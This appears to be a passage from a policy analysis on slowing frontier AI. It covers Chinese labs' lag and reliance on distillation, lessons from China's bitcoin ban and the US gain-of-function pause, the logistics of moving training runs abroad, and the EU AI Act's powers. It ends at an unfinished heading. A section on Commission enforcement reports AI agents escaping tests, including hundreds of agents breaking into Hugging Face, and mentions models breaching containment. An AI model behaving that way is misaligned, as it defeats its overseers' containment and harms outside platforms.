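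Chinese labs' computing may not grow that fast. Computing rented abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and new US rules target the rentals. If China lost both sources and replaced neither, a 16-to-1 computing disadvantage calculated with them included would grow to about 29 to 1. At IFP's conversion rate, this would add nearly three months to China's lag. The loss would probably be smaller, since smuggled chips already in China will keep working.

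Some effects have already appeared. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba's chief executive thinks Alibaba's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Mint reports that both companies are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small labs have less protection and must keep releasing models to raise money. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese lag, which it puts at three to six months, could grow to nine.

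In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won’t take that long". If no Chinese company has matched Fable by early 2027, r has probably fallen. It would still be hard to tell how much of the fall came from losing chips and how much from losing access to American models, because US companies and officials restricted both at about the same time.

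The formula also treats each speed as constant, which may be wrong if AI systems do more of the research. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's ability to build its successors has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. A Chinese lab that came close to the halted American level might get similar help from its own models, and r would then rise as the gap closed.

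### Halting training and delaying release

During a training halt, Chinese labs could keep distilling the American models still on sale, so r might stay near 1 until they had learned most of what those models could teach. To overtake the American labs, they would have to rely on their own experiments. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the speedboat but never passes it. By this reasoning, Chinese labs might catch up within a year of a US training halt and then slow down.

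How much the United States lost would depend partly on when the halt ended. American labs would still own far more chips than their Chinese rivals and could use them as soon as the government allowed. That should help them rebuild a lead, unless a Chinese lab's models were already greatly speeding up its own research.

A limit on computing would set US labs back much less than a complete halt. ChinaTalk argues that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last, so US labs could give up a large share of their computing and lose relatively little ground. At IFP's conversion rate, giving up half would set them back a little over three months, and giving up three quarters would set them back 6.5 months. The US lead would shrink, but it would probably survive even the larger cut if Chinese computing grew no faster than before.

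Delaying the release of US models makes Chinese labs wait longer to distil them. Suppose US companies hold every new model for an extra six months and Chinese labs start seven months behind. If Chinese labs do not depend on American releases, they remain seven months behind the unreleased US models and come within a month of the released ones. If they depend entirely on those releases, they stay seven months behind the released models and fall 13 months behind the unreleased ones. ChinaTalk expects a delay to preserve, and perhaps widen, the gap with unreleased models.

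The delay would work less well if information leaked in other ways. A Chinese company could still steal a model's weights, hire someone who knew how it was made, or buy the training data once the seller's exclusive contract ended. US companies would also lose sales while they held their models back, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the money would go to Chinese labs.

mtslive's *America First* takes the dependence argument further and asks whether the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might be nearly as effective as global action, and much quicker. The author admits that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of US models. Such a measure would help to settle the value of r, but it would have to count borrowed methods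 and data as well as copied answers.

### What Chinese labs could do on their own

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) gives one reason to think that Chinese labs would keep advancing during a US slowdown. It argues that labs use distilled data mainly to give a model a basic grasp of a task before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. China has plenty of experts who could write the starting examples instead, but labs distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

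If this is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese labs' costs and slow them somewhat, but it would not stop their progress. They would still need chips for the reinforcement learning, and chips are their most severe shortage. The argument therefore weakens IFP's estimate of what distillation contributes, but the larger American advantage in computing remains.

Chinese labs also develop techniques of their own. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, the analyst Kyle Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain their progress. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* lists DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a technique that makes models more efficient, among their innovations. ChinaTalk replies that such discoveries help American labs too and that American innovations far outnumber them. It also cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason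 to expect labs with less computing power to find better algorithms faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

That reply is persuasive while American labs are running experiments. During a training halt they would run far fewer at the frontier, and Chinese labs would make a larger share of new discoveries. Overall progress would probably be slower, but the American advantage in new ideas would shrink.

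Some Chinese companies are already trying to depend less on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and a Chinese account in which he said copying Claude might close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. A lab that has worked without distillation for a year or two should lose less when American progress stops.

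Published methods would also remain available during a halt. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how labs with little computing power benefit from reimplementing what others have shown to work, as happened with DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Knowing that a method works saves a follower many failed experiments. Chinese labs could spend part of a US halt working through ideas American researchers had already published.

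Chinese chips are a weaker substitute for Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that they are closing the gap on paper, but that their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years and to accept higher costs on domestic ones when they have to. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips. A long halt would give DeepSeek time to finish, but a halt of six months might end before it had benefited from the move.

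Chinese users can also get American models through a gray market. Middlemen known as transfer stations resell access to Claude through overseas proxies, and ChinaTalk reports that some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has studied the trade, thinks claims of systematic distillation through these middlemen are probably overblown. Students and professors use the same middlemen just to get a good chatbot.

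American companies have tried to close these routes by hiding their models' full reasoning and using classifiers to spot customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% drop in the data distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. A customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code it writes and the sequence of actions it takes, and a Chinese lab can learn from both even when the reasoning is hidden. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

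### What Chinese law requires and how China responded

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under an accompanying technical standard from 2024, companies should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

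The Cyberspace Administration of China could use this process to delay a dangerous model, but the measures were not designed for that. They set no threshold for hacking or weapons capabilities. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train a frontier model and use it for research without filing anything under the measures.

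Beijing may want stronger powers when a Chinese lab builds a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the government will license such a model, restrict it or leave it alone. Thorbecke cites a Reuters report that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would still allow Chinese labs to keep training models.

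Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American slowdown proposals. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, presented Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as two ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the paper that US firms had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead.

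Neither man spoke for the government or for a Chinese AI lab, so their comments are only a rough guide to what Beijing would do. Academic criticism has focused more on distillation. A Fudan University memo (2026) argues that Washington wants to ensure that access to frontier AI and the competition around it stay aligned with American interests.

### Amodei's case for slowing down while restraining China

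In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so s would fall below 1 without reaching zero. He hoped to gain an extra year or two to make models safer before they reached critical levels of capability.

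A delay of that length exceeds the measured Chinese lag. If American labs took an extra year to reach a given level and Chinese labs carried on at r = 1, a seven-month US lead would become a five-month Chinese one. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to Global Times. He proposed pairing the slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would lower r. If pacing halved the American speed, the lead would hold as long as these measures at least halved the Chinese speed.

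Anthropic makes a similar case in its scenarios for 2028, where tighter controls on chips and distillation help democracies build a commanding lead. The company has a commercial interest in this, since Chinese labs sell cheaper competitors to its models. But Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP reach a similar position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are less certain that slowing down is worthwhile at all. They recommend extending the US lead to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations.

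The same controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. The third step in Amodei's November essay was for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline the two governments had agreed to set up. But a Chinese official who already sees the slowdown as containment would find support for that view in a plan that restricts China's chips before asking for its cooperation. Beijing might accept limits on its labs in return for access to chips, but Amodei's plan does not offer that trade.

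## Two earlier national halts and where the work went

No country has halted frontier AI development for long enough to show how much work would move abroad, but two halts in other fields have left records. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017. Bitcoin mining is the closer comparison because it also needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The virus research is less like the AI industry, but the US government stopped funding it because of the risk of a catastrophic accident, and could halt AI for the same reason.

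### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to guess a number. Roughly every ten minutes one computer succeeds, adds a batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins for its owner. The hashrate is the number of guesses all the computers make per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

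The software adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks to maintain the ten-minute average, so miners as a group earn about the same number of coins however many take part. If half the world's computing power goes offline, the remaining miners soon earn about twice as many coins each. A ban in one country therefore gives miners elsewhere a reason to expand.

The Chinese government imposed its ban in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, has estimated each country's share of the world's hashrate before and after:

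| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling for well over a year before the ban (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). It was 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September (CoinDesk, *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining*, 2022).

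The world's total Bitcoin hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, as Rauchs reported in *Geographic shift* (2021). It was lowest on 27 June, at 57 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. The industry took about six months to replace the computing power China had shut down.

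Many Chinese miners already knew how to pack up their machines and set them up elsewhere, though moving to Texas was harder than the moves they were used to. Every year they had gone from Xinjiang, where they used coal power in the dry season, to Sichuan, where the rains made hydropower cheap. During the 2020 wet season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%.

Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China, but its power grid could not support them reliably. The country's hashrate peaked in October 2021, after which repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators.

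### How Cambridge located the miners

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the winnings. A pool's servers receive each miner's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Each pool sends the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance only its miners' total computing power in each country, and the Centre applies the pools' geographic split to the whole world. The pools covered only 32–38% of the world's mining power, and most of them began in China, according to the Centre's *Methodology*.

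A miner can hide his location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes his connection through a server elsewhere. If a miner in Sichuan connects through Frankfurt, Cambridge counts his machines as being in Germany. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together appeared to have more than 9% of the world's hashrate, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

China's sudden return in September is therefore hard to believe. Miners could not have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines in one month. Cambridge thinks it more likely that many had never stopped. They probably hid behind foreign servers in the summer. A distant server slows the connection and costs a miner some income, so they switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

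The fall in total hashrate is more reliable, because researchers can calculate it from the speed at which new blocks appear, without knowing where the miners are. A large share of the world's mining machines did go offline in June. But China's true share in July and August was probably above zero, and some of the growth that Cambridge recorded in other countries probably came from miners in China who hid their location.

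Covert mining was still going on in China four years after the ban. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) cites Hashrate Index figures that put China's share of the world's hashrate at 14% in October 2025. Cambridge's earlier figure of 21% comes from a different data series, so the apparent fall may not be real.

### How much mining leaked abroad

Cambridge's figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. China had 70.9 EH/s in May 2021, or 44% of the world total, according to DSHR's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), a blog post that uses the Cambridge data. Miners elsewhere therefore had about 90 EH/s. By August they had about 121 EH/s, an increase equal to 43% of China's May total. By January 2022 their increase since May equaled about 82% of that total.

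Both percentages are probably too high because they include growth that would have happened without the ban. American hashrate had already risen by two thirds between January and June 2021. The August figure also includes Chinese miners who were using foreign servers. True leakage might have been a quarter after two months and half after seven, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how fast foreign mining would have grown without the ban.

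The data also don't distinguish relocation from expansion by rivals, because they show where a machine is but not who owns it. A Chinese miner who ships his machines to Texas looks the same as a Texan who buys new ones. DSHR attributes the recovery to containers of Chinese machines reaching their destinations, and Rauchs also thinks that miners redeployed some of them overseas. China let the machines leave, but the US government could refuse to license AI chip exports.

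### The American pause on gain-of-function research

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories had led officials to reconsider the risk of this work, which is one form of gain-of-function research. Supporters say the research can show which natural mutations might start a pandemic, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

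The officials planned a 12-month review, according to *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The funding pause lasted 38 months, until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lifted it on 19 December 2017 in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

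NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, at 14 or more institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. These were a small part of the field, since NIH's infectious-disease institute had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal 2013. The final number was 21, and 10 of those projects later received exemptions, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and the exempted projects got funding while the pause was still in force.

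The government stopped funding the experiments but did not make them illegal. It ended work under federal contracts, but it could only ask scientists who already had grants to pause. According to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014), scientists with private or foreign funding could legally continue, although the government encouraged them to stop too. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that the moratorium should also cover privately funded experiments.

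The pause reached at least one foreign laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had proposals for bird flu work that were approved before October 2014 and then put on hold. No US law prevented him from doing the experiments in Rotterdam, but he had asked for American money. When the pause ended three years later, he said he hoped to resubmit the proposals.

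There is little evidence that other projects moved abroad. Researchers outside the United States could have taken some of them on. *Gain of Function Research*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that US-affiliated scientists contributed to only about half of the relevant papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. But that count also includes loss-of-function studies, which weaken a virus, and it does not compare foreign work before and during the pause. Only 21 projects were involved, so a handful could have moved without visibly changing the number of papers.

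Some foreign work continued with American money because NIH decided that the pause did not cover it. In 2016 NIH allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to continue a project carried out partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers had to stop and tell NIH if their altered coronaviruses grew more than ten times as well as the originals. The health department's inspector general found in 2023 that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth's grants effectively.

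### Funding conditions that reach foreign laboratories

President Trump blames the Covid-19 pandemic on gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute, while Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, denies that the United States funded such research in China. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order that goes further than the 2014 pause. It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country whose oversight falls short of American standards.

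The order also uses federal grants to restrict research that recipients pay for with other money. Under every new life-science grant or contract, the recipient must certify that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's rules. If it violates this certification, it can lose its current federal funding immediately and its eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years. A university could lose a federal cancer grant because one of its virologists used a private donation to run a prohibited experiment in Bangkok. These penalties would not affect a laboratory in Shanghai with no American money or partners.

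The government turned the order into detailed rules in July 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work anywhere and for any life-science research in a country of concern. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

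The policy still does not ban privately funded work, and an interagency group is considering what to do about it. Universities with federal grants must monitor some of their privately funded research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A private company that takes no federal money can avoid this monitoring requirement.

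Funding conditions would be weaker against frontier AI developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers rather than federal contracts. To use the same method on AI, the government would have to withhold something developers need more, such as chips or access to American customers.

### What a training run needs

Chinese miners moved a large electrical load. A good mining machine in 2021, such as the Antminer S19 Pro, made 110 trillion guesses a second and used 3.25 kilowatts. China's 70.9 EH/s would have required at least 640,000 of these machines, drawing about 2.1 gigawatts. Many machines were older and less efficient, so the real total was probably higher.

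But miners could divide that load among hundreds of sites. Each machine makes its own guesses and needs only a basic internet connection, so ten machines in a Kazakh warehouse can earn money on their own. The chips in a training run, by contrast, have to keep exchanging results. At each step, every chip uses part of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change, and the chips combine their answers before the next step.

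One full set of changes to a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is two terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit internet line would take 27 minutes, whereas a training step usually takes seconds. Developers therefore put the chips close together on a very fast network. They can also connect a few large sites, as Google did to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, but they cannot yet train a frontier model on machines scattered across hundreds of warehouses.

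The length of a training run depends on its size and the number of chips:

time = C / (N × p × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed and u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Suppose a developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips wants to perform 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer achieves 40% of that. The run takes 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the site needs 200 megawatts.

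A run ten times larger would take more than three years at the same site, or about eight months on a one-gigawatt campus with 500,000 chips.

The chips are not very hard to transport. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,900 tonnes. Cargo planes could carry them in a few dozen flights if the US government allowed the export. The developer would also need a building with liquid cooling and a 200-megawatt power supply, which is much harder to find at short notice.

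A training run also needs more skilled staff. When a mining machine breaks, the others keep working, but when a chip fails during training, the whole run may have to stop and restart from a saved copy. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have almost 50 a day. Engineers in California can handle many of these remotely, although a US halt might forbid that. Someone on site still has to replace the broken parts.

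The model's weights are the easiest part to move. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, though resuming training requires several times as much data. The weights are also easy to steal. A miner who loses a machine to a dishonest guard loses a few thousand dollars, but an AI developer could lose a model that cost billions. The developer would have to trust the foreign site's owner, staff and government, which would rule out some places with plenty of electricity.

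### Where a training run could go and how long it would take

Companies announced several large AI sites outside the United States and China in 2025. The capacities and dates below are their plans at the time, and data centres often open late:

| Site | Planned capacity | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts in 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 megawatts | 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 |
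| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 megawatts | No firm date |
| Fouju, near Paris | 1.4 gigawatts | First operations by 2028 |
| Google, Visakhapatnam, India | About 1 gigawatt | In stages through 2030 |

If they open as planned, the Narvik site and the first part of Stargate UAE would each be large enough for the 116-day run. Only the full Abu Dhabi campus, or the French or Indian site later in the decade, could finish the ten-times-larger run in less than a year. Malaysia also has a large cluster of data centres in Johor, some of which Chinese labs rent, but many operators share that capacity.

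Abu Dhabi looks like the strongest candidate on size. The full campus that includes Stargate UAE is supposed to reach five gigawatts, and the Emirati government strongly supports it. But OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and as American companies they would have to obey a US halt. A developer trying to escape the halt might do better at a smaller site with a non-American operator, although that site would probably still use American chips.

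How long a move takes depends mostly on what is already in place abroad. A developer that rents a suitable cluster there could copy its files and start training within days or weeks. If other customers were using the cluster, the developer would have to wait or pay them to leave.

If the developer found a building with enough power but no chips, it might need four months or more. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, which was exceptionally fast. A new campus takes longer. Builders broke ground at Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and OpenAI was running its first workloads there about 13 months later, with most of the site unfinished.

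With the 116 days of training included, a relocated run could finish about four or five months after a halt if a cluster were ready, eight months if only the building were ready, and 17 months if the developer had to build a campus. Chinese labs might take seven to 14 months to reach the level at which American labs halted. An American developer with a foreign cluster could therefore pass that level first, if US law did not stop it.

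Companies may also move before a halt begins. By the time China banned mining, much of the industry had already left or had grown up in other countries. If AI developers expected a US halt, they could reserve computing power abroad in advance and store copies of their training data there. The US government would then have only days or weeks to stop the work from restarting abroad.

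## What the EU AI Act can stop outside the EU

Nearly all the developers that the European Union might want to stop are in the United States or China, with Mistral in Paris the main exception. The EU's strongest leverage over foreign developers is control of access to its market of about 450 million people. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can take a dangerous model off that market wherever its developer is based, but the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run.

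### How the Act binds a foreign developer

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer places one on the market by first making it available in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this includes offering access through an API and uploading the model to a public repository. The Act therefore covers a Californian company that sells access in Berlin and a Hangzhou company that posts weights people in Berlin can download.

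Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but Article 101 provides for fines on the developer, not the representative.

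The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips running at 40% of peak speed would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent.

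A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the AI Office may hear of a large training run before it ends.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks developers must address, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the model. Developers with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, according to the European Commission.

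Most large Western developers show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### From a finding to a restriction

The Act gives the Commission a series of powers over these models:

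| Article | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists sends the AI Office a formal alert | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission asks the developer for documents and information | It needs to check compliance |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model, through an API or with access to source code | The information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
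| 93 | The Commission requests safeguards, or asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | The Commission fines the developer | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, deliberately or through negligence |

The Commission can ask for information without an alert from the panel, and an alert can lead directly to an evaluation. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Its clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation, so the Commission could argue that it may remove a model from the market before evaluating it, although a court might doubt that such a measure was necessary.

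A developer that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. For one with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be a severe penalty for a small lab if the Commission could collect it.

Developers also have a right to be heard. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product checks to them where needed. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US order in June 2026. The EU's procedure is fairer to developers, but while the Commission followed it, a dangerous model could remain on sale for weeks.

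### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By early December it had asked many questions but had not announced a formal evaluation, restriction or fine for any general-purpose model.

The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright, because they had not published summaries of their training data. Arab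 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the Commission evidently believes the Act applies to them.

The Commission became more forceful after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, more than 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

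On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, a regulator that relies on their reports could miss the finding that should trigger a restriction.

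The 60-member scientific panel helped write those questions, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The panel met again on 23 November to plan its work on cyber risk, loss of control and other subjects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account mentions no formal alert under Article 90.

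The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has asked experts how evaluators could work inside the companies. In November, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

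### A US lab with European customers

Suppose a San Francisco lab sells worldwide access to the power-grid model from the opening example, and the AI Office confirms the danger. The Commission could ask the lab to add safeguards, limit access to approved security firms, or withdraw the model from the EU. Because the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab could close its European accounts within a day.

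Customers in Canada and Japan would keep their access to a model withdrawn from Europe. An attacker in Toronto could still use it against a power grid in Poland, so the withdrawal would do little to protect Europeans from a cyberattack. It would work better against a danger that comes from using the model in Europe, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. The lab might decide to fix the model everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version, but the Act would not require that.

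Training in California would also continue. The Commission could argue that a pause in training counts as a safeguard under Article 93, because Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. But the strongest measures in Article 93 all limit the model's availability. The lab could challenge a request to pause in the EU's courts, or leave the European market and continue training.

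The code of practice offers a better argument for stopping training. Its signatories promise to assess a model's systemic risks throughout its life, including before release, and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. A signatory that found the power-grid capability halfway through training and had no adequate safeguards would therefore have to stop, wherever its chips were. However, the lab makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, and it can leave the code and show compliance another way. The Commission would have to prove that the lab had breached its duties under Article 55, probably months after the training run had finished.

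### A Chinese lab that publishes its weights

If a lab in Hangzhou trains the same model and posts its weights on a public repository, it has placed the model on the EU market, and the open licence does not exempt the lab from the rules on systemic risk. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork and from having to appoint a representative, but only if the models have no systemic risk.

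The 10²⁵ threshold might not catch the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3's training compute is a third of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may exceed it, but the Commission would have to base any designation of an efficient model like V3 on its capabilities. The Commission might not know about those capabilities until the weights were public.

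The Commission could then ask the lab to take the weights down. The lab could delete its own page within minutes, but it could not delete copies that others had downloaded. A company with a fast connection can download even a trillion-parameter model in under an hour and then share it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it. A developer can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it has no comparable control over downloaded weights.

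European authorities would have more success with companies that build products on the weights. If a firm in Munich sold a hacking tool based on the model, German regulators could act against it under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. They could not use those rules against a hobbyist who ran the model at home, because the Act's duties for people who use AI systems do not cover personal, non-professional use. Criminals, whether in Europe or elsewhere, would also keep their copies.

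The Commission would have to act before publication to stop weights from spreading. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But it would first need to know that the model existed, and then get access from a lab that might have no staff or income in Europe. A €15 million fine would put little pressure on such a lab, because European officials cannot seize money in Hangzhou without Chinese help.

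The lab could also try to escape the Act with a licence that forbids use in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the lab clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Act would not stop the lab from training its next model in either case.

### A lab that keeps its model to itself

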